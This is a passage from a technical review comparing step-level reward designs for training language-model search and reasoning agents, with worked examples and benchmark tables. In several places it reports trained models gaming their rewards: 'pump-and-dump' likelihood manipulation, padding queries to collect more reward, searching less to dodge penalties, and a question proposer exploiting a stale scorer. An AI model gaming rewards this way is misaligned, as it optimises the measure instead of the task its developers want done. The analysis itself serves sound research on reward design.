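| Total, before rounding | | 0.80 | 2.83 | 2.91 | 2.47 |

Tao and colleagues set the offset ε to 0.1 in training. Without it, the reward could grow indefinitely as the gap shrank towards zero. Raising the likelihood from 0.99 to 0.999 would earn 2.3, more than any search in the table, even though it makes almost no difference to the final answer. With the offset, it earns 0.09.

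In an ablation with Qwen3-4B on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, GRPO with outcome rewards alone scored 30.0. Adding the raw change in log-probability as a step reward raised the score to 32.4. Dividing that change by the remaining gap gave 34.6, and using the log ratio gave 35.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the order of the last two is uncertain. The formulas also produce rewards of different sizes, which changes the weight of the step rewards relative to the outcome reward. When Tao and colleagues increased that weight in steps in another test, the score rose from 33.6 to 35.6, then fell to 34.5 and 31.1. Some of the log ratio's advantage over the raw change could therefore come from a better weight rather than a better formula.

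### Searches that pay off later

All the formulas in the table give the first search very little, although the agent could not have found the river without knowing the town. The pattern is common in web search, where a query returns only a list of links and the likelihood jumps when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore averages the changes over the current tool call and the next few, with less weight on later ones:

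$$c_t^{(K)}=\frac{\sum_{u=t}^{m}\gamma^{\,u-t}\,\delta_u}{\sum_{u=t}^{m}\gamma^{\,u-t}},\qquad m=\min(t+K-1,\,n)$$

Here *n* is the number of tool calls in the rollout. Tao and colleagues use *K* = 3 and γ = 0.8, so a call and the two after it have weights 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the ε = 0 column of the table, the first search's reward rises from 0.06 to (0.06 + 0.8 × 1.12 + 0.64 × 1.73) / 2.44, or about 0.85. The second search's reward becomes 1.39, and the third's stays at 1.73 because no search follows it. When the window reaches the last tool call, as it does for all three searches here, TRACE also adds a share of the rollout's outcome advantage.

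IGPO gives each turn the sum of its own reward and all later ones, without discounting in the reported experiments. Leaving aside the outcome reward and IGPO's normalization, the three searches receive 0.80, 0.79 and 0.45 on the probability scale. The first search has the largest total, even though it gained the least by itself.

Both rules can credit a search for a later gain that did not depend on it. If the agent repeats its first search before moving on, the repeat changes nothing and has a one-step reward of zero. TRACE's look-ahead still gives it about 0.82, because two productive searches follow.

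The length of the window makes a large difference. Qwen3-4B scored 34.7 and 35.6 on BrowseComp-Plus with moderate windows, but 28.9 with the longest, below plain GRPO. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from later turns that have little to do with the search being scored, as the repeated search would suggest. The model scored 30.0 without any likelihood-based step rewards, but that run does not show how much the look-ahead contributes, because it removed the rest of the likelihood-based credit too.

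### The telescoping sum

Write $s_t$ for any score of a prefix, whether a probability, a log-probability or TRACE's log ratio. Adding up the changes over *n* steps gives

$$(s_1-s_0)+(s_2-s_1)+\dots+(s_n-s_{n-1})=s_n-s_0$$

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last scores remain.

The intermediate log-probabilities cancel in the sum, so an agent cannot earn more by taking detours. Suppose the average log-probability of the reference answer is −2.0 for the question alone, −3.0 after a first step and −1.5 after a second. The rewards are −1.0 for the first step and +1.5 for the second. Their total is +0.5, the same as the reward for a single step from −2.0 to −1.5. An agent that retrieves a misleading page and then corrects the error gains nothing by repeating this ten times.

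This protection depends on negative rewards. If a developer replaced them with zero, for instance to avoid discouraging exploration, the rollout above would earn +1.5, three times its real progress, and every further fall and recovery would add to the total. Training would then reward the model for making the answer less likely before making it more likely again.

The protection also applies only to the plain sum. TRACE's look-ahead removes it, as in the repeated search example, and Tao and colleagues accept this loss in order to reward searches whose benefit comes later. Discounting later rewards also removes the protection, as does IGPO's normalization, which subtracts a group average from each turn's reward.

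### A step reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use the telescoping sum to make a stronger claim in *TIPS*. They build on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell about potential-based reward shaping, which gives every state a score called its potential and rewards each action by the change in potential. Under standard conditions, adding these rewards does not change which policies are optimal.

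The potential in TIPS is the log-probability that a teacher model, a frozen and occasionally refreshed copy of the policy, gives to any accepted answer:

$$\Phi_t=\log\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{\text{teacher}}(a^{(m)}\mid h_t),\qquad r_t=\alpha\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

The sum runs over the *M* accepted forms of the answer, and α sets the size of the reward. If the teacher gives "Nagold" a probability of 0.30 and "River Nagold" 0.10, the potential is log 0.40. Tang and colleagues considered that such a sum takes too much computation in general, but question-answering datasets often list only a few accepted forms.

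Once the rollout ends, Xie and colleagues set the potential to zero. With *R* as the outcome reward and no discounting, everything the rollout earns from turn *t* onwards is then

$$R+\alpha\sum_{u=t}^{T}(\Phi_u-\Phi_{u-1})=R+\alpha(\Phi_T-\Phi_{t-1})=R-\alpha\,\Phi_{t-1}$$

The extra term depends only on the prefix before turn *t*, so what the model writes in that turn cannot change it. The term therefore acts as a baseline and does not affect which action is better.

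In the slower river rollout, with α = 1 and one accepted answer, the three searches earn 0.18, 1.90 and 0.75. The final turn earns 0.16 because the potential rises from log 0.85 to zero, which brings the total to 3.00. A rollout whose searches find nothing earns zero for each search and 3.00 in its final turn, even if its answer is wrong. The step rewards add up to 3.00 for every rollout on this question, so the rollouts' total rewards differ only through the outcome reward.

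The guarantee thus limits what the model can learn from the step rewards. When every rollout on a question fails, *R* is zero throughout, and the total reward from any prefix onwards equals $-\alpha\Phi_{t-1}$ whatever the model does next. PPO's critic, a second network trained to predict rewards, would learn to predict this amount, leaving no advantage. But if the potential already tracks the chance of success, the critic has less left to predict, and the updates become less noisy. Any lasting benefit of TIPS should therefore come from steadier training, which Xie and colleagues also describe as its purpose.

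IGPO and TRACE do not return the potential to zero at the end. From turn *t* onwards, IGPO's information gains add up to $P_{T-1}-P_{t-1}$ before normalization, so a rollout gets a higher reward if its searches make the reference answer likely, even if the model then answers wrongly. This provides a learning signal when all the model's answers are wrong. It also changes the training objective, since the best policy for the combined reward may no longer be the one that answers most questions correctly. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards the tokens of each search query for information gain, also produces a learning signal when every rollout in a group fails. A method cannot provide this signal and keep the guarantee behind TIPS, because the guarantee requires that the step rewards give no rollout an advantage over another.

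### Rewarding only new records

Mathematical reasoning has no search turns, but a model can mark its steps, and the likelihood can fall and recover over a derivation as it can over a series of searches. For this setting, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose marginal information gain (MIG). They are a different group from the one behind IGPO. MIG keeps a "historical watermark", the highest average log-probability that the reference answer has reached so far, and rewards a step only for exceeding it:

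$$w_0=\ell_0,\qquad w_t=\max(w_{t-1},\ell_t),\qquad g_t=w_t-w_{t-1}$$

With log-probabilities of −2.0, −3.0 and −1.5, the first step leaves the watermark at −2.0 and earns nothing. The second raises it to −1.5 and earns 0.5, where a plain difference would give the two steps −1.0 and +1.5. The purpose is to stop what Wang and colleagues call "pump-and-dump", in which a trace first lowers the likelihood and then collects a reward for restoring it. MIG achieves this without negative rewards, which the plain difference needs. Its rewards also telescope:

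$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}g_t=w_n-w_0=\max_{0\le t\le n}\ell_t-\ell_0$$

In this example, the watermark and the plain difference give the same total, 0.5, because the last prefix is also the best. If the two steps come in the other order, giving log-probabilities of −2.0, −1.5 and −3.0, the plain differences total −1.0 but the watermark total is still 0.5. Under the watermark, a trace that reaches a useful intermediate result and then abandons it for a wrong approach keeps its full reward, and only the separate outcome reward counts against it.

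A maximum is also sensitive to noise. Steps that stay below the highest likelihood so far add nothing to the reward, but Wang and colleagues point out that a longer trace has more chances to exceed it by accident. Plain differences don't have this problem, because an accidental rise in the middle of the trace cancels out when the likelihood falls again.

In the default version of the stepwise reward, the code adds up a trace's step rewards, normalizes the total within the group and applies the resulting advantage to every reasoning token, so individual steps don't get separate credit. All traces in a group start from the same $\ell_0$, so the advantage depends only on the highest likelihood that each trace reaches. This makes MIG closer to the whole-trace rewards discussed earlier, except that it uses the likelihood at the best step boundary instead of at the end of the trace.

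Wang and colleagues compared the watermark reward with rewarding the likelihood at the end of the trace, using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and average accuracy on four text benchmarks. Rewarding the final likelihood gave 60.5%, hardly more than the untrained model's 60.1%, while the watermark reward without any correctness reward gave 63.0%. They attribute the gain to identifying progress at individual steps. But if every reasoning token gets the same advantage, the step boundaries affect only which prefix determines the score.

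Another variant tests step-level credit more directly by splitting the same watermark total among the individual steps. It averaged 64.4%, against 64.9% for the matching version that gives all reasoning tokens the same advantage. The difference is too small to interpret from single runs, but it shows no sign that finer credit helped. This fits Zhang's view that agents need finer credit more than reasoning does.

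### Gains over outcome-only training

The fairest comparison for a step reward is a model trained on the same questions with outcome rewards alone. Scores before training are much lower, so measuring gains from that baseline would credit the step reward with improvements that outcome rewards already produce.

| Method and model | Test | Before training | Outcome reward only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
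| IGPO, Qwen2.5-3B | Seven question sets, word overlap | – | 32.3 | 47.6 |
| IGPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven question sets, word overlap | – | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| TIPS, Qwen2.5-3B | Seven question sets, exact match | – | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| TIPS, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven question sets, exact match | – | 37.3 | 41.7 |
| TRACE, Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| TRACE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
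| MIG without self-distillation, Qwen2.5-3B | Four text benchmarks | 60.1 | 63.9 | 64.9 |

The outcome-only method is PPO for TIPS and GRPO or an equivalent for the others.

TRACE raised Qwen3-4B's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 7.2 to 35.6. Plain GRPO, which rewards only the final outcome, produced 22.8 of those 28.4 points, or about 80%, and the step rewards added the other 5.6. The proportion was similar for the larger model, but there the best outcome-only method was GSPO, which scored 39.7, less than three points below TRACE. Both models trained on synthetic questions that each required several linked documents from an offline collection, with up to 60 tool calls per rollout. TRACE also beat every outcome-only method on three open-web benchmarks. Across all four tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0 with TRACE and 29.5 with GRPO.

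Part of this advantage comes from faster learning. With the larger model, the TRACE checkpoint after 160 training steps scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus than the outcome-only checkpoint after 200. Tao and colleagues also find that rollouts lengthen earlier under TRACE. Early in training, a long search usually ends in a wrong answer, so an outcome reward discourages it, while TRACE can reward the useful calls within it. Training curves under TRACE also level off higher than those under outcome-only training, although all of these comparisons rest on single runs.

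IGPO reports the largest improvement, 15.3 points, for the 3-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to all-wrong groups, which a weaker model produces more often. The 7-billion-parameter model gains 6.8 points over their own GRPO run and 4.8 points over the published average of 53.9 for DeepResearcher, an earlier agent trained on outcome rewards. They follow DeepResearcher's experimental settings.

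In the paper's ablation, information gain without any outcome reward averaged 34.4 with the smaller model and 52.8 with the larger one, both slightly above outcome rewards alone. It did better on all four datasets whose questions chain several facts together, such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and worse on all three datasets of mostly single-fact questions. This pattern is the same for both models, which makes it more convincing than the averages. It is also what one would expect if the step reward mainly teaches the agent to connect searches.

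Each reward alone scored far below the combination, which reached 47.6 with the smaller model. This is likely because information gain trains the searches but does not reward the turn in which the model writes its answer, while the outcome reward trains that turn but provides little information about the searches.

TIPS also generally helped more on questions that require several facts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, trained with at most four searches per question, exact match rose by 8 to 10 points on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, but by less than 1.5 points on each of the three single-fact datasets. The exception was Bamboogle, which also requires several facts but improved by only 1.4 points.

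In the same experiments, TIPS beat GRPO by an even wider margin, 41.7 to 28.5, but the GRPO run collapsed during training and ended below GRPO's score with the smaller model. PPO is the more informative baseline, though it also lost accuracy late in training. Some of TIPS's improvement over PPO may therefore come from avoiding that decline, which is consistent with a reward that cannot change the best policy. Xie and colleagues also tested PPO with simple rule-based rewards for each turn, such as a reward for a correctly executed tool call. This lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 37.3 to 29.5, so giving rewards more often is not enough by itself to improve accuracy.

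The reported improvements for IG-Search are smaller. With Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 43.0% exact match on seven question sets, 1.6 points above the strongest baseline with one reward per rollout. The step reward added about 6.4% to training time.

MIG's results are harder to attribute to its step reward. In task-specific training, the full method beat GRPO on all eight datasets, by 2.2 points on grade-school mathematics and by 11 points on two sets of science questions. But the full method also fine-tunes the model on its own correct responses, and for questions with images it reduces the reward when the answer is equally predictable from a blank image. The ablations come from a second experiment that trained on broader data. On text questions, the watermark reward without the fine-tuning scored 1.0 point higher than outcome rewards, as the table shows. On image questions, the same version scored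 53.0%, compared with 54.2% for outcome rewards alone and 59.0% for the full method. The step reward therefore has no demonstrated benefit on image questions without the fine-tuning.

The developers of each method ran all of these comparisons themselves. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, provide an outside test, though they have a competing reward to promote. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two collections of tool-use tasks and repeated each run with three random seeds:

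| Success rate (%) | Outcome reward only | IGPO | TIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 18.5 ± 5.5 | 20.1 ± 5.2 | 18.6 ± 5.8 |
| ToolBench | 38.8 ± 3.5 | 39.5 ± 3.2 | 34.8 ± 3.5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. IGPO's lead over outcome rewards is well within one standard deviation on both collections, while TIPS matches outcome rewards on one and scores lower on the other. Kim and colleagues suggest that both methods give too little reward to early correct steps in long rollouts. TRACE's look-ahead addresses this weakness, but they did not include TRACE in their comparison.

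Unlike a search task, a tool-use task can have several valid sequences of actions and no single correct answer string, so any reward based on the likelihood of one reference answer is a poor measure of progress. Tao and colleagues expect the same difficulty with programming, where the result may be changes to several files. Given the variation between seeds, differences of one or two points in the developers' own results, such as those between TRACE's formulas or MIG's variants, could easily disappear in a repeated run, but IGPO's 15-point gain with the smaller model is unlikely to be chance alone.

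## Choosing the scoring model and the comparison context

A reward for a change in answer likelihood is the difference between two likelihoods, so its meaning depends on which model computes them and which context is used for the second. IGPO uses the policy being trained and TRACE uses a frozen copy of the starting model, but both compare the answer's likelihood after each step with its likelihood after the previous step. Other methods compare the answer's likelihood given the agent's evidence with its likelihood given no documents, irrelevant documents, or the most helpful part of the evidence.

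### The current policy or a frozen copy

When a policy scores its own steps, the reward for each step depends on how much it adds to what the policy already knows. Suppose training repeats the river question until the policy gives "Nagold" a probability of 0.70 before the search that finds the river and 0.80 after it. The reward for that search is now 0.10. With a frozen copy as the scorer, the probability would still rise from 0.15 to 0.80, for a reward of 0.65. The lower reward is right if the policy has learned the geography and no longer needs the search. If it has only memorized the answer to a training question, the lower reward discourages a kind of search that it will need on new questions. A frozen copy avoids this problem but keeps rewarding searches that have become redundant.

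Tao and colleagues chose a frozen copy to keep scores stable across policy updates and to prevent the scoring model from becoming another learned reward model. Dou (2026) gives similar reasons in *CIGPO*, which uses a frozen model to reward an agent for each document it reads. Freezing the model keeps rewards from drifting during training, makes the scores reproducible, and matches the reference model that GRPO already uses for its KL penalty. Dou concedes that the rewards can be no better than this model's probabilities, which may be unreliable for long or ambiguous answers. The paper doesn't compare the frozen model with the current policy as the scoring model.

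*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compares a frozen scoring model with using the current policy as the scorer. It trains a model to ask the user a clarifying question when a query is ambiguous, and rewards the question for its information gain. On PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial documents, the model trained with the frozen scorer reached an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) of 79.5% and asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries. With the policy as scorer, these figures were 60.7% and 23%. The paper attributes the difference to scores that change as the policy changes. The policy may learn to guess the most likely meaning of an ambiguous query, which would make the reference answer more probable without a clarification and leave less to gain from asking, but the ablation doesn't test this.

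Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, found a case where a frozen scoring model did worse than an updated one. They train a proposer to write questions and a solver to answer them by searching, while a separate scoring model rates the proposer's questions by answer likelihood. The scoring model starts as the untrained base model, and the latest solver replaces it after each round of training. When they kept the base model for the second round, the solver's validation reward fell from 0.363 to 0.243. When they replaced it, the validation reward barely changed, from 0.378 to 0.373. Yet the solver's reward on its training questions was higher with the base model. Qian and colleagues infer that the proposer had already adapted to the base model and was writing questions that were easy for the solver, so the solver scored well without improving on other questions.

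These results are compatible. In the clarification experiment, the current policy scored its own steps and changed with every update. In Dr. Free, the scoring model never rates its own output and changes only between rounds. A periodically refreshed copy of the policy, as in TIPS, could provide stable scores without falling far behind the current policy. But each ablation compared only two settings, so neither shows how often to refresh the copy.

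A policy can also score itself, as in IGPO and IG-Search, which both report better results than training without step rewards. However, self-scoring makes the reward harder to interpret as a measure of progress. In IG-Search, the average gain per search rose from about 0.15 to 0.61 during training, which could reflect better queries or a change in the model doing the scoring. The share of searches that return a document containing the answer is a better measure, and IG-Search also beat its baselines there.

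The error an outdated copy introduces depends on what the copy has to predict. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) bounds this error for rewards based on sampled continuations. Suppose the copy and the current policy differ by at most ε in total variation at each decision, meaning that no set of possible choices differs in probability by more than ε. If *L* decisions remain and the final score lies between 0 and 1, an action's credit can change by at most 2 min(1, *L*ε). For ten remaining decisions and ε = 0.02, that is 0.4. Computing an answer's likelihood involves no further searches, so if the two models' distributions over complete answers differ by at most ε, a gain in probability can change by at most 2ε. A gain in log-probability has no such bound, because the logarithm magnifies small differences between low probabilities.

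### A final memory compared with no memory

The simplest comparison removes the evidence altogether. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, use it for agents that read a long document in chunks and keep a short written memory, from which they eventually answer. Write $\ell(a^*\mid c)$ for the average log-probability per token of the reference answer in context *c*. The reward for the final memory *M* is

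$$r=\ell(a^*\mid q,M)-\ell(a^*\mid q,\varnothing)$$

where ∅ stands for an empty memory and the policy supplies both probabilities. Only the final memory gets a score, and the resulting advantage applies to every token the agent wrote, so individual memory updates do not receive separate credit.

Even an excellent memory produces little gain when the model can almost answer the question without reading, but the gain can be large on a hard question. Han and colleagues therefore normalize the gains for each question across its successful rollouts, the only ones that receive this reward. This also cancels the empty-memory term, which is the same for all of them, just as $P_0$ cancels for whole traces.

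The empty memory affects InfoMem's reward only on questions where exactly one rollout succeeds, because the code then keeps the raw gain. If the answer's log-probability is −0.2 given the final memory, that gain is 0.8 when the log-probability given the empty memory is −1, and 2.8 when it is −3. On all other questions, InfoMem in effect rewards the likelihood of the answer given the final memory.

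Han and colleagues also tested whether this likelihood can identify real evidence. For each question from the SQuAD reading-comprehension dataset, they combined the supporting passage with two fabricated versions in which a language model had changed the decisive facts. They ranked the three passages by each measure and averaged the reciprocal of the true passage's rank. This average is 1 if the true passage always comes first and about 0.61 if the order is random. The likelihood gain scored 0.977, compared with 0.792 for the best measure based on the model's attention and about 0.72 for text-similarity models. The fabricated passages probably often lacked the reference answer's words, so the test may partly measure whether a passage contains the answer.

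In training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 512 examples, InfoMem scored 19.5% on CorpusQA, which tests combining evidence across documents, compared with 16.4% for outcome rewards alone. On LongMemEval, which tests memory of long conversations, it scored 12.8% compared with 10.0%. Since the empty-memory term usually cancels out, these gains come mainly from favouring the better of several successful memories.

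### Documents from other questions

*IG-Search* rewards individual searches and adds the gain directly to the advantage of the query tokens, without first subtracting a group average. Any bias in the comparison therefore affects training. An empty context is shorter than one with documents and places the answer at a different position, which can change the answer's probability whatever the documents say. IG-Search avoids this difference by replacing the retrieved documents with documents from other questions in the same training batch:

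$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\ell(a^*\mid C_t)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(a^*\mid C_t^{(j)})$$

The real context $C_t$ includes all earlier steps, the current reasoning and query, the retrieved documents and the model's summary of them. Each comparison context $C_t^{(j)}$ replaces the current documents and summary with those from a randomly chosen search for another question. IG-Search uses three such contexts and averages the log-probabilities computed with them.

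The paper works through the question "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?", whose answer is Maximilian Wundt. The answer's log-probability is −2.07 after the first search and −0.41 after the second, for "Wilhelm Wundt father". With random documents in place of the second search's results, it would have been −1.15. Measured against the previous turn, the second turn earns a reward of 1.66, while IG-Search measures against the random documents and gives the search 0.74. The 0.92 difference is the gain that occurs even with irrelevant documents, presumably because the model has just written that it needs to find Wilhelm Wundt's father.

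The larger figure suits a reward for the whole turn, since the model is also learning to reason and write queries, while the smaller figure is better for judging what the search returned. However, IG-Search still gives a reward of 0.74 to a search that mostly confirms an answer already in the first search's documents. Because each search has its own comparison context, these rewards do not telescope, and the formula lets repeated confirmations add to the total. In practice, the trained 3-billion-parameter model made only 1.3 searches on single-fact questions, compared with 2.0 for the same training without the step reward.

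The choice of comparison had a clear effect on that model's average exact match across seven question sets:

| Comparison for the step reward | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Random documents and summary | 43.0 |
| Random documents, original summary | 42.8 |
| Lowest-ranked results for the same query | 41.4 |
| No documents or summary | 40.3 |
| No step reward | 40.3 |

Comparing with an empty context was no better than having no step reward. Comparing with the lowest-ranked results did somewhat better, but these are still somewhat related to the question, which reduces the contrast. The second row is harder to explain. If the original summary already states the answer, replacing only the documents should remove most of the gain, yet accuracy hardly changes. The precise size of the reward may therefore matter less than the formula implies. The experiment did not test comparison with the previous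 turn. The paper reports a 2.9-point lead over IGPO's published F1 score, but the two methods used different search engines, training data and group sizes.

When the model already knows the answer, comparing a retrieved page with random documents can give a small or even negative gain, although the page is correct. For the capital of France, the retrieved page raised the log-probability of the answer only from −0.28 to −0.15, a gain of 0.13. For the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, the gain was −0.24. The retrieved page gave the right year, 1889, but also mentioned that construction started in 1887, which made the model less certain than it was with irrelevant documents. IG-Search therefore sets gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. This affected 36% of searches at training step 50 and 28% at step 200.

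It also multiplies the remaining negative gains by 0.1. Without that reduction, the model learned to avoid penalties by searching less, and average accuracy fell to 39.1%, lower than with no step reward at all. Two further corrections compress gains above 3 and divide each reward by the length of the query. Without the division, the model wrote needlessly long queries to collect the reward on more tokens, and accuracy fell to 40.8%, so the formula alone does not produce the reported improvement.

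With all the corrections, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0 ± 0.5% over three random seeds, compared with 40.5 ± 0.8% for AutoRefine, which is essentially the same training without the step reward. The advantage was 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3 points at 14 billion, so it was not confined to small models.

### The strongest shortcut

A likelihood gain can show that a set of documents helps the model without showing that the model needs all of them. This distinction matters for Qian and colleagues, who want their proposer to write questions that require several passages. An earlier system, Dr. Zero, rewards its proposer for questions that are difficult for the solver. When Qian and colleagues reproduced it with a 3-billion-parameter model, the proposer wrote almost all of its supposedly multi-step questions without searching, and 96% of the answers were already in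 the passage it started from.

Dr. Free instead gives the proposer a chain of linked facts from a knowledge graph, with a passage for each entity. The proposer writes a question whose answer is the last entity, and the scoring model compares the full evidence with the best alternative:

$$g=\ell(a^*\mid q,c_{\mathrm{full}})-\max_{b\in B}\ell(a^*\mid q,b)$$

The set *B* contains the question alone, the starting passage, the results of a single search for the question, and each later passage in the chain by itself. If any of these makes the answer as likely as the full evidence does, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is $3\tanh(g/3)$, which stays close to *g* for small gains and never exceeds 3. A positive reward also requires that the formatting is correct, that the answer is the intended one, and that it appears in a passage other than the starting one.

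In one case, about Lake Ontario and the Saint Lawrence, the gain was +1.42 when Qian and colleagues left the starting passage out of *B*, and −0.95 when they included it. That passage alone made the answer more likely than the full evidence did, so the question did not need the other passages. Training results also depended heavily on which shortcuts the reward took into account. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter solver's average exact match across seven question sets:

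| How the proposer learns | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Margin over all shortcuts | 37.5 |
| Leaving out the single search | 36.0 |
| Leaving out the question alone | 33.0 |
| Leaving out the individual later passages | 32.1 |
| Leaving out the starting passage | 31.6 |
| Difficulty for the solver instead | 34.3 |
| No proposer training | 30.6 |

Without the starting passage in the comparison, training the proposer improved the solver by only one point. Leaving out any shortcut other than the single search made the reward worse than the difficulty reward it was meant to replace. The maximum therefore protects only against the shortcuts that developers include. For example, *B* contains no pairs of passages, so a question meant to need three passages could earn a reward even if two were enough.

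Qian and colleagues audited 100 questions from each method by asking GPT-4o to answer them from the shortcut contexts. GPT-4o could answer 88% of Dr. Zero's questions from a single passage, but only 5% of Dr. Free's. The audit used the same kinds of shortcut as the reward, so it cannot detect others.

Dr. Free's solver averaged 37.1 ± 0.6% over three runs, compared with the 32.6% originally reported for Dr. Zero. Fifty proposer updates took 0.82 hours instead of 7.88. Much of this saving comes from the proposer not searching at all, so replacing sampled answers with likelihoods saves less time than these figures suggest.

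### One page, three rewards

The river question shows how these comparisons can give different results for the same page. In this invented case, the agent has already found Hesse's birthplace, Calw, and the model gives "Nagold" a probability of 0.50. In the next turn, the agent writes that the river is probably the Nagold, searches for confirmation and retrieves a page on Calw that mentions both Hesse and the river. The probability rises to 0.90. For simplicity, one model supplies all the probabilities.

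| Comparison context | Probability there | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Previous turn | 0.50 | +0.59 |
| Same turn with random documents | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| Strongest shortcut: the Calw page alone | 0.92 | −0.02 |

Comparing with the previous turn rewards both the page and the model's correct guess. When the comparison uses random documents, the guess is already in the context, so the page earns less than half as much reward, and IG-Search would set that gain to zero. The two gains differ mostly because of what the model already knew. If it had known nothing about Calw's river, the first two probabilities might have been 0.05 and 0.06, and the gains would have been almost equal at 2.89 and 2.71.

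The third result would remain close to zero even then, because the Calw page is enough to answer the question without the first search. This is correct for Dr. Free, since the question does not need two pages, but using the result to reward the search would be a mistake, because the agent would get almost nothing for finding the one page that contains the whole answer.

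## Estimating a step's value by sampling continuations

A likelihood reward is small for a step that helps only after further searches, such as the one that finds Hesse's birthplace, Calw. A reward based on sampled continuations can reflect what such a step makes possible later, because each continuation runs to a final answer.

### The estimate and its error

The estimated value of a step, $\hat V_t$, is the fraction of *K* sampled continuations that the checker marks as correct. If six of eight continuations from the Calw prefix end in "Nagold", $\hat V_1$ is 0.75. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one computed from random samples. A good checker accepts equivalent forms of the answer, so the reward, unlike a likelihood, does not favour one wording.

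The estimate is correct on average for any *K*, but a single estimate can be far off. The number of successes among *K* independent continuations follows a binomial distribution, which gives these standard errors for one estimate and for the difference between two:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat V_t)=\sqrt{\frac{V_t(1-V_t)}{K}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat V_t-\hat V_{t-1})=\sqrt{\frac{V_t(1-V_t)+V_{t-1}(1-V_{t-1})}{K}}$$

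With a success probability of 0.5 and *K* = 8 continuations per prefix, each estimate has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.25. Most single steps change the chance of success by less than 0.25. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 requires 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 200 continuations from each prefix.

| True step value | *K* | Error of one estimate | Error of a difference | Chance of at least one success |
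|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.09 | 0.125 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.05 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 57% |
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 15% |
| 0.02 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 98% |

In the invented figures for the river question, the confirming search leaves the step value at 0.90. With eight continuations sampled before it and eight after, the two estimates still differ about 64% of the time, so the search usually gets a reward or a penalty even though it did not change the value. Each estimate also affects two rewards, so if chance raises $\hat V_1$, the first search's reward is too high and the second's is too low by the same amount.

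Low success rates cause a different problem. When the true value is 0.02, eight continuations include a success only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases the estimate is zero, so a step that doubled the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02 gets the same estimate as one that reduced it to zero. When a success does occur, the estimate is at least 0.125, more than six times the true value. It takes 149 continuations to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

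If the code uses the difference directly as a reward, these errors average out over many updates, as GRPO's penalties for useful searches in failed rollouts do. Sampling continuations is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the noise more than using the same computation for additional rollouts would.

### Labels for a process reward model

One way to limit the cost is to sample continuations once, before reinforcement learning, and train a process reward model to predict the results. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did this for mathematics. From *N* continuations of a partial solution, they define two labels for its last step:

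$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if at least one continuation reaches }a^*\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{\text{number that reach }a^*}{N}$$

The soft label is $\hat V_t$. The hard label is 1 if at least one of the $N$ continuations reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The rationale is that the model should be able to reach the answer from a sound step but not from a faulty one, although models sometimes reach correct answers from wrong steps. A step with value $V$ gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-V)^N$, so the label depends on $N$ as well as on the step.

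Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school problems by hand to check the automatic labels. With a 70-billion-parameter model writing the continuations, hard labels were 86% accurate at *N* = 4 and became less accurate as *N* increased, because more continuations give a faulty step more chances to be labelled good. If the model reaches the right answer after a faulty step one time in twenty, that step has a 19% chance of being labelled good with four continuations and a 56% chance with sixteen. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as *N* increased.

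Even so, Peiyi Wang and colleagues found little difference between reward models trained on hard and soft labels when they used them to choose among finished solutions. They kept the hard labels because these were simpler to train on. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) later measured how well the reward model classified individual steps, and found 70.1% accuracy with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels. Errors on individual steps matter less when choosing among finished solutions, since a reward model can misjudge several steps and still rank the right solution first.

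Math-Shepherd's training set contained about 440,000 solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations for every step. If solutions averaged five steps, that is 17.6 million continuations. Once trained, the reward model needs only one pass to score a new step.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues then used the reward model in PPO, with a reward at the end of each reasoning step. These are the results for Mistral-7B, compared with PPO using a trained outcome reward model, which scores only the complete solution:

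| Accuracy (%) | Before PPO | Outcome reward model | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| MATH, competition problems | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Outcome rewards produced more than half of the improvement on both tests. The step rewards added 2.3 and 1.7 points.

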